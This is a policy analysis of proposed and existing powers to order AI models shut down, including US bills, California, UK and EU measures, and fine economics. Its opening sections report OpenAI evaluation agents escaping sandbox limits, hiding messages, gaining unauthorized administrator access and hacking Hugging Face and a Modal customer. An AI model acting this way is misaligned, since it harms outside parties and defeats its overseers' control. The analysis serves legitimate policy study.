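The break-in that prompted the bill shows how much depends on these definitions. In May and June 2026, OpenAI was training several research models that it did not intend to release. It ran their agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that mostly had no internet access but could fetch software packages from an internal server. Agents found ways to use that server to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

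OpenAI had several chances to notice this activity. An internal team saw some of it in late May. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, but on-call staff let the evaluation continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On July 4 the agents overloaded the server and it failed. OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to erase the message board, and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations. By July 8 the agents had set up a new board and were back on the internet.

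The evaluation, called ExploitGym, asks a model to break into software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI ran it with reduced safeguards to measure the most its models could do. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any of its models, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents began looking for answers on other companies' computers. On July 9, one of them took control of an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud platform. The next day, an agent found exposed login credentials for Hugging Face, and over the following two days agents used previously unknown software flaws to spread across several groups of its servers. One agent described the attack in its written reasoning as "arguably unauthorized".

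Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced on July 16 that an autonomous AI agent system had broken in. The company reported that the system had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but it found no evidence of tampering with public models. OpenAI began stopping the evaluation runs on July 19, after another alert, and connected its agents to the break-in a day later. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role on July 21 and identified the models involved as GPT-5.6 Sol, which had been released, and a more capable unreleased model. Its August account attributes most of the attack to the unreleased model, although GPT-5.6 Sol agents reproduced one exploit and copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset. OpenAI has since deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model.

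### Would the bill have allowed an order?

The break-in at Hugging Face grew out of an evaluation, and the bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Tom's Hardware concludes that an identical break-in probably wouldn't trigger the emergency power, and there is a good argument for this. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment but leaves "other structured testing" undefined, so that phrase could cover tests whose controls fail. The agents were also still trying to solve ExploitGym tasks, and nobody at OpenAI had ended the evaluation.

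The opposite reading seems to me to fit ordinary language better, but its legal basis matters more because a court would decide. Judges often interpret a general phrase in light of the specific term beside it. If red-teaming requires a controlled environment, "other structured testing" should require some control too, and Hugging Face's live servers were not part of anyone's test.

The purpose of the exclusion supports the same conclusion. It exists so that companies can provoke dangerous behavior in the laboratory without reporting each result, and that reason no longer applies once the behavior harms an outsider. The exclusion also may not cover the events of May, because agents first reached the internet during training runs, and training a model is different from testing it.

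It is also unclear whether the bill applies to OpenAI's unreleased model. The bill defines covered technology by its development cost, whether or not anyone outside the company can use it. OpenAI describes the model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so it may well have passed the $100 million threshold. But a covered company must offer "such technology" to third parties and earn money from it. If "such technology" means the same model, OpenAI was not a covered company with respect to the prototype. Broadband Breakfast reads the bill this way, describing covered systems as those offered to third parties, and Lieu's office likewise refers to incidents involving a "deployed" model.

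On the broader reading, OpenAI is a covered company because of its commercial models, and its duties extend to every model it runs that is expensive enough. This reading fits the bill's purpose better, since a company's most capable model is often one it hasn't released. The narrower reading would also lead to an odd result, because the Secretary might have been able to restrict GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the attack but has many ordinary users, while having no power over the prototype that did most of the damage.

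If the bill did apply, loss of control would be the trigger that fits best. There were no deaths, and neither company reported anything close to $100 million in damage. Nobody reported that the agents resisted a shutdown instruction. They did hide messages in folder names, which might count as concealment, but OpenAI describes this as a way to communicate and doesn't say it was meant to fool the monitoring.

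Even loss of control is open to dispute. OpenAI could argue that the agents pursued the exact goal it gave them, which was to solve the evaluation, and that only their methods were unintended. Its July statement describes them as "hyperfocused" on finding a solution. The government would have a strong reply, because the agents got around restrictions on internet access and gained administrator rights without permission, which resembles the bill's example of a model changing its safety restrictions. Some agents also stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials for the group. OpenAI itself lists agents adopting other agents' goals among the causes of the incident.

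An order would probably have come too late to prevent much. Hugging Face knew by July 16 that an AI agent had attacked it, but the Secretary needs a company to send the order to. OpenAI didn't connect the attack to its own runs until July 20, and by then it was already stopping them. Officials could still have made sure that the company preserved the evidence and kept the prototype offline. They would have needed to know about the June 27 alert to stop the break-in. Even if OpenAI had recognized a covered incident that day, the bill's 15-day deadline would have allowed it to report as late as July 12, when the agents were already spreading through Hugging Face's servers.

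### The case for the bill and the objections to it

The sponsors' basic argument still holds despite these problems. No federal law requires a company to be able to stop its frontier model. In *AI is already too powerful*, Lieu (2026) uses the Hugging Face break-in to argue that Congress should require this before a disaster. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network compares shutdown controls to the brakes that let a car go fast, because customers will trust agents with more important work if someone can stop them. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute points to controlled tests in which models tried to disable their oversight and copy themselves to other servers. The bill would exclude those tests, but they are a fair reason to prepare for the same behavior in ordinary use.

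Lieu's office also cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability. The poll is evidence that voters support requiring companies to have the capability, but it is much weaker evidence on whether they want the Secretary of Homeland Security to decide when a company must use it.

Lisa Klaassen and Frazier call kill-switch proposals "dangerously unclear". This bill does specify who gives the order, but their complaints about what an order shuts off and when it is justified are sound. The text does not make clear whether an order can cover an unreleased model or whether a failed test counts as an incident. Congress could correct most of these drafting faults in a page or two without giving up a shutdown power.

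Rewriting the definitions would not answer objections to the switch itself. Bhargava expects some opposition because these controls are expensive to build and existing systems don't necessarily have them. CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* argues that mandatory kill switches would threaten the security of critical infrastructure. The Clipper Chip was an encryption chip, promoted by the US government in the 1990s, that had a built-in way for officials to decode messages. The comparison is imperfect because the AI Kill Switch Act would leave the controls with the company and give the government no direct access to them. But an attacker who gained control of a company's shutdown mechanism could cut off every customer at once, including hospitals and power companies. Companies that host their models already face some of this risk because they can turn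 them off. CISA's rule could reduce it by requiring two employees to approve a full shutdown, though this would slightly slow the response.

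## How do California, the United Kingdom and the European Union assign the power to stop a model?

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has had the power to force a frontier model off the EU market. California has only recommendations to create such a power, and the British government rejected the idea in September. In Washington, the FRONTIER Act would give the Secretary of Commerce a power that competes with the one in the AI Kill Switch Act, and it describes the procedure in far more detail.

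| Text | Status in December 2026 | Who decides | Required finding | What stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | The company | None; the company writes its own conditions | Training and every copy the company controls |
| California's November 2026 recommendations | Recommendations, not law | "The state" | An emergency | The company's models |
| UK amendment NC12 | Proposed in June 2026; the government rejected the idea | Secretary of State | Reasonable grounds to believe that AI has contributed to a system compromise posing a catastrophic risk | Data centers, or AI systems in them |
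| EU AI Act, Article 93 | In force | European Commission | That the step is "necessary and appropriate" | The model's availability in the EU |
| FRONTIER Act | Federal bill, not passed | Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk | All or part of a model's development, deployment or internal use |

### California: from the company's switch to the state's

California's SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener wrote and the legislature passed in August 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut down their models but would not have let any official order a shutdown directly. It applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly, which meant halting the training and every copy or modified version under its control. The developer's safety plan would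 have had to describe when it would use this ability. The attorney general could have sued and asked a judge for an injunction.

The bill would also have required companies that rented out large computing clusters to be able to shut down a customer's models, whether the customer was training or running them. This provision got less attention than the shutdown requirement for developers, but it would have helped if a developer refused to act.

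Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He objected mainly to the threshold, arguing that a model's size and cost are poor guides to how people use it and that a smaller, specialized model might be just as dangerous. He did not argue against off switches themselves, so he could revive the idea two years later without contradicting himself. His objection applies equally to the $100 million threshold in the AI Kill Switch Act.

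SB 53, which California enacted in 2025, does not require companies to shut down models, but it could create that duty indirectly. According to the California State Assembly's summary, large developers must follow the safety plans they publish. If a company promises in its plan to switch off a model under certain conditions and fails to do so, the attorney general can seek a penalty. But the company decides whether to make that promise, and it can later revise the plan.

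In an executive order of September 2026, Newsom asked a group of experts how the state and companies could make sure that dangerous models get shut down. He also told agencies to speed up work on two new laws, one on independent verification organizations and one creating a registry of AI auditors. The Government Operations Agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, followed on November 18. Four outside experts advised on it: Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer, and the professors Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich.

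According to the Governor of California, the report recommends that companies develop "verified" protocols for containing and shutting down their models. SB 1047 relied more on the developer's own account of its shutdown switch. The report also recommends letting the state cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Unlike an emergency order, a cap could apply before anything had gone wrong, and it would cover internal work that customers never see.

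The governor's announcement gives the shutdown power to "the state" without naming an official or defining an emergency. Legislators will have to settle both, and Governor-elect Becerra's pledge to sign a shutdown power into law doesn't narrow their options much. They could choose the Office of Emergency Services, which the agency consulted for the report. Under SB 53, the office already receives incident reports and companies' assessments of catastrophic risks from models they use internally. It is used to making decisions at short notice, but its experience is mostly with fires and earthquakes.

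California could also give the power to a new regulator. In January, the California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) reviewed a proposed ballot measure to create an independent California AI Safety Commission with authority over frontier AI companies. A commission could hire people who understand the models, but it would take time to set up, and its commissioners might struggle to reach a decision overnight. Whichever body holds the power, its orders would also have to survive a legal challenge over how far a state can regulate a service used nationwide.

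### The United Kingdom: a switch at the data center

The British proposal began as an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates security rules for essential services such as energy, water and health care. Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed it with 11 Labour, Conservative, Plaid Cymru and independent co-sponsors. The House of Commons debated it on June 16, four days after Lutnick's letter to Anthropic. In that debate, recorded in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, cited the loss of Fable 5 as an example of a foreign decision that could derail Britain's plans for digital government.

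Sobel's clause would have let ministers write regulations giving the Secretary of State "last-resort powers" to shut down a data center, or an AI system running in one. UK Parliament's *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026) would require the Secretary of State to have reasonable grounds to believe that an important computer network had been compromised, that an AI system had caused or contributed to this, and that the result posed a catastrophic risk. Large-scale disruption of essential services, serious damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life would qualify. The Secretary of State would then have seven days to report the decision, with reasons, to Parliament.

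Data center operators would have had to install the equipment needed to comply, keep a secure channel open to the Secretary, and hold regular drills. After a shutdown, an operator would have had to report the incident and take steps to prevent another before resuming work. Breaking these rules would have been a crime.

The clause also went further than any of the American proposals, because officials would not have had to rely on the company to obey. A fine works only if the company decides that paying it would cost more than complying. The regulations could have let officials themselves close the premises or turn off the systems if the Secretary reasonably believed that an operator was committing this crime or was about to. The operator could then have asked the High Court to cancel the measures or award compensation.

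However, the drafting does not clearly make it a crime to refuse a shutdown order. The crime covers breaches of the rules on equipment, communications, drills and restarting, and the power to enter and switch things off depends on that crime. An operator with compliant equipment and a full record of drills could refuse a shutdown order and argue that it had broken none of those rules. Ministers could have fixed this by including a duty to obey shutdown orders in the regulations. The AI Kill Switch Act has the same gap.

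The clause applies to AI systems available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to providers of essential services. It would not have covered unreleased models either, such as the prototype that attacked Hugging Face, however much damage they did.

The Commons did not add the clause to the bill. In the House of Lords, the Liberal Democrat Tim Clement-Jones proposed similar powers, calling them a "vital safety net" against a runaway system (ITPro, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*). In early September ministers were still exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious national security risks (Howse, 2026, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*). A week later the government rejected the kill switch. The Cabinet Office said that the country "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call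 for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack by rogue AI*). It argued that blocking a model in Britain would achieve little if the model remained available elsewhere (Slashdot, 2026, *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*, summarizing a BBC story).

That argument holds for an agent that attacks a British hospital from servers in Virginia, because a British order to a British data center would not stop it. It is weaker if the dangerous system is part of Britain's own infrastructure. If an agent that helps balance the electricity grid starts ignoring its operators, switching it off in Britain solves the immediate problem, even if the same model keeps running in Chicago. Greater London is also Europe's largest data center market, as Sobel pointed out, so a British order could reach a good deal of hardware.

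The government chose to seek more information about AI risks. *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), a statement by the minister for AI, announced planning for incidents in which agents cause serious harm and raised the possibility of using the bill to identify "near misses". On October 19 the government proposed its own amendment, which Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes as a way to learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats.

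In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) describes the amendment as much broader than that. Smith says it would let the government inspect AI companies, test their models or make them run tests, and penalize those that refuse. It could reach developers abroad, because a company might count as a "critical supplier" if a British energy supplier uses its model. Smith objects that Parliament had very little time to examine these powers. The Commons considered the Lords' changes on November 24, and the bill was not yet law on November 28, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

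The bill also lets the Secretary of State direct regulated companies to act for national security reasons. In an emergency, a minister could perhaps use this power to make a power company disconnect a dangerous AI system. Such directions may be less open to scrutiny than Sobel's shutdown orders. A minister assured the Conservative MP Ben Spencer that some part of Parliament could examine even redacted directions, then sent a letter that Spencer described as saying "something slightly different", according to Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Seventh sitting) Debate* (2026).

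### The European Union: a request with a fine behind it

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. The process can begin with a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The AI Office, the Commission's specialist unit, can then evaluate the model, and the Commission can open a "structured dialogue" with the company. If the company offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that offer legally binding and close the matter. The Commission can make its request if the talks fail or if it decides not to hold them. A company that ignores the request faces a fine.

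Under Article 93, the Commission can request measures to reduce a risk only if its evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, which roughly means a large-scale risk from the most capable models. The article doesn't repeat that condition for withdrawing a model, although withdrawal is a harsher step. A court would probably still expect at least as much evidence for a withdrawal, because EU law requires official measures to be proportionate.

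The procedure is better suited to a model whose risks emerge over weeks than to one that is already carrying out an attack. A company normally gets at least ten working days to respond before the Commission acts, though the Commission can skip this wait in urgent cases. Article 93 sets no deadline for compliance, so the Commission would have to include one in its request.

A withdrawal would apply only in the EU. Companies can withdraw a model from one region, since they already release models at different times in different places. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the United States, companies had delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU and 7% in the United Kingdom. Blocking users by territory is much easier than blocking them by nationality, which Anthropic could not do in June. But an agent running in Texas could still attack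 a company in Lyon after the Commission had withdrawn the model from the European market. The power also concerns models on the market, so it would work poorly against an unreleased prototype.

### The FRONTIER Act: a federal order with an end date

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would give the Commerce Secretary the power to suspend or restrict a frontier model after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines this as a present or impending risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model would have to contribute by helping someone with a weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control.

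Compared with the AI Kill Switch Act, this test allows earlier action but requires a much greater danger. Commerce could act on a dangerous ability before anyone had used it. But if a model had only hidden a few actions from its monitoring software, Commerce would have to show how this could lead to a catastrophe. The Hugging Face break-in would have been a hard case because, although it was certainly a cyberattack without oversight, the known damage was far below $1 billion. Commerce would have had to argue that the same agents might soon do something much worse.

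The bill would also have changed the argument over Fable 5. It excludes risks from information that people can already get in similar form from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. Anthropic's evidence that eight other models could reproduce the Amazon exploit would therefore not have met the exclusion. The company could still have argued that such help was "publicly available", because the bill does not count publicly available help with a weapon.

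The order could be limited to particular users or uses, or apply only while a certain safeguard was missing. It would have to describe the dangerous conduct, set a timeline for compliance and state the conditions for lifting it. If a fix could remove the danger, the order would have to describe the fix. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic contained almost none of this.

In an emergency, the Secretary could issue a provisional order before completing the full finding. The company would normally get notice and a chance to correct the problem first, unless the danger was too imminent. A provisional order would last at most 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding on the current facts. The company could apply to have the order lifted and would get an answer within 14 days. Congress would receive a copy of each order within three days.

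Two provisions would make an order harder to evade. The order would automatically cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so a company couldn't retrain the model slightly and release it under another name. It would also bind anyone who knew about the order and helped the developer break it, which could include a cloud company that kept renting servers to the developer.

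Unlike Article 93 and the British amendment, the bill explicitly covers development and internal use. The emergency power also has no revenue threshold, so it would apply to a young company's first model.

### Should an order target the model or the data center?

An order aimed at a model is usually more precise than one aimed at a data center. In June, for example, Anthropic's other models stayed online. Shutting down a data center could also cut off a bank's website and a hospital's records, and the dangerous model might keep running in other data centers, some of them abroad.

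An order to a data center is more useful than an order to the developer when the developer can't or won't help. If someone is running stolen or publicly released weights on rented servers, the developer can't stop them, but the owner of the servers can. The owner also has less reason to refuse an order, since it loses one customer's rent while the developer may lose its main product. That difference is smaller if the owner has invested in the developer, as Amazon has in Anthropic.

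Sobel's clause offered both options, but I think SB 1047's version of the second switch was better. It would have required operators to be able to cut off a single customer's models, giving officials most of the benefit of a data center order without closing the whole data center. This power would be a sensible backup in any of these laws if an order to the developer failed.

### Should a politician or a specialist decide?

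Specialists are better placed to judge whether a model is dangerous. In June, for example, they could have tested whether the Amazon technique gave attackers anything new. Britain's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical specialists and evaluates models before release, according to Narayan, but Sobel's plan did not include it. Specialists without a political stake would also have been harder to accuse of pursuing the Trump administration's feud with Anthropic.

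But whoever decides must also weigh the danger against the harm of cutting off hospitals and businesses, and voters can hold an elected government responsible for that choice. A British Secretary of State has to defend it in Parliament. American cabinet secretaries are unelected but answer to an elected president. A specialist agency may also hesitate to shut down the industry it works with every day.

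Splitting the job between specialists and a politician seems better than giving all of it to either. The specialists would publish a finding about the danger, and the politician would decide what to do about it. The FRONTIER Act goes some way toward this. The Secretary must consult an Under Secretary for AI Security and, if the department has published methods for assessing the risk, apply them before making a full finding. But the Secretary appoints the Under Secretary and doesn't need their agreement. The arrangement would be stronger if the specialists worked outside the Secretary's control and could publish a disagreement. A provisional order could still come first, so their work wouldn't delay an emergency response.

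### One authority or several?

Giving several authorities the power to stop a model makes it more likely that at least one will act on a real danger, but also more likely that at least one will order a needless shutdown. Suppose three authorities decide independently, and each has a 30% chance of failing to act on a real danger. All three would fail about 3% of the time. If each also had a 5% chance of ordering a needless shutdown in a given year, the chance of at least one such order would be about 14%. Whether the added protection justifies the extra needless shutdowns depends on how bad the danger is and how quickly a company can get a mistaken order lifted.

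In the EU, the Commission oversees general-purpose models, while national authorities can order many of the products built on them off the market. French officials might therefore be responsible for a hospital tool built on another company's model, while the Commission is responsible for the model itself. This division is workable as long as both sides share what they know, since a fault in the model could appear first in the product.

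Congress could accidentally create a worse overlap by passing both the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act as written. The FRONTIER Act would be the only route by which any federal official, including the president, could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Any other such order would be unenforceable unless the law behind it expressly referred to the FRONTIER Act's emergency section, and the AI Kill Switch Act does not. A company could then argue that Homeland Security had lost its shutdown power in the most dangerous cases. The sponsors could prevent this by adding one sentence that specifies which department acts when.

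The restriction doesn't bind states, so California could still act if Commerce did not. But California and federal officials would often learn about a danger from the same company's report. If the company didn't report the danger, both would probably miss it, so the chance of failure would be well above the 3% in the example. A second source of information, such as an outside auditor with access to the model, might therefore help more than a second official with the power to stop the model.

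## How large must a daily penalty be before obeying is cheaper than refusing?

A company saves money by obeying only if the daily penalty, discounted for the chance that it never has to pay, exceeds what it gains by leaving the model running. The AI Kill Switch Act's highest fine, $20 million a day, is easily large enough for a company just above the bill's revenue threshold, but probably too small for the largest developers. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $222 million a day by the end of October, so the company takes in $20 million in a little over two hours.

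### How a fine would build up

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, a company could be fined up to $2 million for each day of any violation, such as lacking a working off switch or failing to report a covered incident. The maximum rises to $20 million a day for violating the subsection on emergency orders. That subsection also requires companies to preserve records, so a company that switched off its model but wiped the records could face the higher fine too.

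The penalty accrues from the first day of the violation, but the company pays nothing until Homeland Security has notified it, offered it a hearing and ruled against it. Suppose a company defies an order on March 1 and gives in on March 31, and officials hold a hearing in June and rule against it in September. They could fine it up to $600 million for the 30 days, but the fine would come five months after the danger had passed. The text sets no deadline for any of these steps and no procedure for Homeland Security to collect an unpaid fine, though the Secretary could presumably ask the Attorney General to sue for it.

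Even the first day is open to argument, because the company only has to act "as soon as practicable".

Both figures are maximums. In setting the amount, the Secretary must consider how serious the violation was, how long it lasted, how culpable the company was, and whether it had broken the law before, tried in good faith to comply, or disclosed the violation voluntarily. The list leaves out the company's size and the money it made by refusing. The Secretary could consider these under a catch-all for any other factor "that justice may require", but the fine still could not exceed $20 million.

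A company might also break several parts of the emergency subsection at once. If leaving the model running, failing to warn users and deleting records counted as three violations, the maximum would be $60 million a day. But the text sets one daily maximum for violating the subsection, so it seems more likely that a company would face a single fine per day. Anthropic faced similar uncertainty, with much higher stakes, under the export rules in June.

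### What other laws and bills would charge

The FRONTIER Act, also introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would set a maximum penalty half as large for defying an order, at $10 million per violation, with each day counting as a new violation. It lists no factors for setting the amount, so a judge would have more freedom than the Secretary of Homeland Security. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), the discussion draft from which the FRONTIER Act was developed, did not provide for emergency orders. The later bill keeps the draft's fine of up to $1 million a day for breaking transparency and reporting rules.

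Moran's reporting bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), would fine a company up to $2 million for a violation and treat each further day as a separate offense. The procedure resembles the one in the AI Kill Switch Act, but this bill explicitly lets the Commerce Department ask the Attorney General to recover an unpaid fine.

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would instead set a minimum fine but no maximum. The bill, from Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, would require developers to submit their most powerful models to the Energy Department for testing. A developer that refused, or released a model without taking part, would pay at least $1 million a day. In principle, a court could set a fine large enough to make any company comply. But the bill doesn't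 specify who sets the amount, by what procedure or on what grounds, and a judge would probably hesitate to impose $200 million a day based on one sentence.

If a company ignores a request from the European Commission to restrict or withdraw a model, Article 101 of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, or €15 million if that is more.

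| Text | Status in December 2026 | What it punishes | Maximum fine | Who sets it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | House bill, not passed | Violating the emergency-order rules | $20 million a day | Secretary of Homeland Security |
| | | Any other violation | $2 million a day | Secretary of Homeland Security |
| FRONTIER Act | House bill, not passed | Violating an emergency order | $10 million per violation per day | A court |
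| | | Breaking transparency, reporting or verification rules | $1 million per violation per day | A court |
| | | Running a model without registering | $10,000 a day (fixed) | A court |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | House bill, not passed | Breaking the reporting rules | $2 million per violation per day | Secretary of Commerce |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Senate bill, not passed | Refusing federal testing, or releasing a model without it | None; the minimum is $1 million a day | Not specified |
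| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft | Breaking transparency or reporting rules | $1 million per violation per day | A court |
| EU AI Act | In force | Ignoring a Commission request, among other breaches | 3% of yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission |

The maximum European fine, 3% of the previous financial year's turnover, equals about 11 days of revenue for a company of any size if its revenue is steady. A frontier developer's revenue usually isn't steady, and if it has grown fivefold since that year, the maximum fine equals only about two days of its current revenue. The fine also doesn't grow with each day of refusal, so a long refusal costs no more than a short one unless the Commission opens a new case.

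California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set a fixed maximum penalty for each violation. In its 2025 plans for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, the British government instead proposed fining companies up to £100,000 a day for ignoring an instruction to deal with a security threat. That might worry a water company, but a frontier developer could easily afford it.

### The break-even point

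A simple model shows when a fine is big enough. Refusing an order for T days pays if

B × T > q × F × T + L

B is what the company gains per day by keeping the model running, F is the daily fine, and q is the chance that officials impose the fine and the courts uphold it. L is every other loss from refusing, such as customers leaving or prosecutors charging an executive.

If L is zero, T cancels out and refusing pays whenever B is greater than q × F, however long the refusal lasts. The total fine rises every day, but so does the company's total gain from refusing, so a daily fine that is too small to make obeying cheaper on the first day will still be too small on the hundredth.

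The simplest estimate of B is the company's whole revenue. At the AI Kill Switch Act's threshold of $500 million a year, a company takes in about $1.4 million a day, and a $20 million daily fine is more than 14 times that. Refusing would be profitable only if the company thought it had less than a 7% chance of having to pay. At $50 billion a year, a company takes in about $137 million a day, and the fine is about 15% of that. Even if the fine were certain, the company would gain $117 million for each day it refused. The fine equals a day's revenue for a company that takes in $7.3 billion a year.

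The largest developers are now far beyond that point. *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (EconoTimes, 2026) takes its figure from the company's filing with securities regulators. A run rate projects recent sales over a full year, so it can exaggerate if the latest month was unusually good. Anthropic's revenue for the whole third quarter was $16.8 billion, or about $183 million a day (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports*).

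| Annual revenue | Revenue per day | $20 million fine (AI Kill Switch Act) | $10 million fine (FRONTIER Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $1.4 million | 14.6 times daily revenue | 7.3 times |
| $3.65 billion | $10 million | 2 times | Equal |
| $7.3 billion | $20 million | Equal | 50% |
| $50 billion | $137 million | 15% | 7% |
| $67 billion (Anthropic, third-quarter pace) | $183 million | 11% | 5% |
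| $81 billion (Anthropic, end of October) | $222 million | 9% | 5% |

The last two rows also show how quickly a fixed fine can lose its deterrent effect. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026) reports a warning in the filing that growth may slow sharply, but Anthropic's daily revenue would have to fall by about 90% to match a fine of $20 million a day. Federal agencies raise most civil fines each year to keep up with inflation, which is why the export fine is $374,474 rather than a round number, but an increase of a few percent a year would do little here. The AI Kill Switch Act lets the Secretary update which companies and models it covers, but not raise the fines.

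These figures count against the claim in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* that the Hawley-Blumenthal minimum of $1 million a day would hurt even the largest companies and probably stop them from treating fines as a cost of doing business. Anthropic now takes in $1 million about every six and a half minutes. That amount would badly hurt a start-up, but a large developer would notice a fine only if a court set it far above the minimum.

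### What a company really loses by obeying

Whole-company revenue overstates B, because an order usually stops one model while the company keeps earning revenue from its others, as Anthropic did in June. Some customers of the suspended model will also switch to another model from the same company.

Suppose the restricted model brings in 40% of Anthropic's current revenue, or about $89 million a day, and customers shift half of that spending to its other models. Obeying then costs the company about $44 million a day, more than twice the maximum fine. If the model brought in only 15% of revenue, with the same shift in spending, obeying would cost about $17 million a day. A $20 million fine would then be enough as long as the company thought it had at least an 83% chance of paying it. The two models in the June case had been out for only three days, so a fine of this size might well have exceeded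 what Anthropic was earning from them.

Shutting down a model also saves a company some of the cost of running it, though the saving may be small in the short run. Anthropic's filing lists $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all of it for computing capacity and related infrastructure. EconoTimes reports that $451.6 billion of this is due by the end of 2030, an average of just under $300 million a day. If the company has already promised to pay for the chips, leaving them idle saves little more than electricity. The company could use them to train a new model or serve an older one, but with bills this large, it would find a long shutdown of its main product very hard to sustain.

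Such contracts could make a cloud company more willing than the developer to obey a shutdown order. The FRONTIER Act's fine also applies to anyone who knowingly helps a developer break an order. If the developer has to pay for the servers whether or not it uses them, the cloud company loses almost nothing by cutting off the model, so even a modest fine should persuade it to do so.

Taxes and shareholder lawsuits can make a fine a stronger deterrent than its face value suggests. American companies generally can't deduct government fines from their taxable income. At the 21% federal corporate tax rate, a profitable company needs about $25 million in pre-tax profit to cover a $20 million daily fine, which would raise the break-even point to about $9.2 billion a year. Directors of a Delaware corporation also breach their duty to it if they knowingly have it break the law for profit, so shareholders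 could sue them for choosing to pay the fine and keep disobeying the order.

Such losses belong under L, and they deter a short refusal more than a long one. If defiance cost the $50 billion company $5 billion in lost contracts and lawsuits, it would have to refuse for at least 43 days to profit, because it gains $117 million a day after paying the fine. That might be enough protection if the danger passes within a month, but it would do little to enforce an order with no end date, which the AI Kill Switch Act allows.

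### The lower fine for missing controls and hidden incidents

The $2 million fine may work better than the $20 million one, at least for the capability duty. A company that neglects its shutdown controls saves engineering costs, which are much smaller than the income from a model. Suppose keeping a reliable switch working in every data center costs $100 million a year. At $2 million a day, a company that went without one for a year would risk a fine of up to $730 million, so building the switch would be cheaper if the company thought its chance of being caught and fined was more than about 14%. Whether the chance is that high depends on how often officials inspect.

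The reporting duty is harder to enforce with the same fine, because a report can lead to a shutdown order. In the Anthropic example, if the company expects that reporting an incident would lead to 30 days without the model, it would expect to lose about $1.3 billion by reporting. Hiding the incident for a year would cost at most $730 million, and nothing if nobody found out. The fine for not reporting therefore has to account for how much the company expects to lose if it reports.

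### A fine that starts small and arrives late

A daily fine puts the least pressure on a company early in an emergency, when officials most need it to obey, because little has accrued. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company that defies an order for two days owes at most $40 million. In July, OpenAI's agents took about that long to spread through Hugging Face's servers.

The company's own losses, on the other hand, may come right at the start. Suppose that Corvane, the invented freight company, earns $2 million a day from its model and is ordered to suspend it for ten days. Obeying would lose it $20 million in revenue, while refusing risks a fine of up to $200 million, so obeying is cheaper unless Corvane thinks its chance of paying the full fine is below 10%. But if missed sailings would also drive away customers with contracts worth $300 million, refusing protects $320 million and is cheaper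 even if Corvane is sure to be fined. A bigger fine could make obeying cheaper again. It might be better, though, to let the model finish guiding the ships already at sea, since that would remove most of the reason to refuse.

Raising the fine over time would not solve this either. Suppose the daily maximum started at $20 million and doubled every week. A company with $222 million a day at stake would still earn more than the fine for the first four weeks. It could refuse for 28 days, pay $2.1 billion in fines, keep more than $4 billion and then obey. Congress could instead add a large fixed penalty, owed as soon as a company defies an order, to the daily fine. In the model, this would raise L from the first hour.

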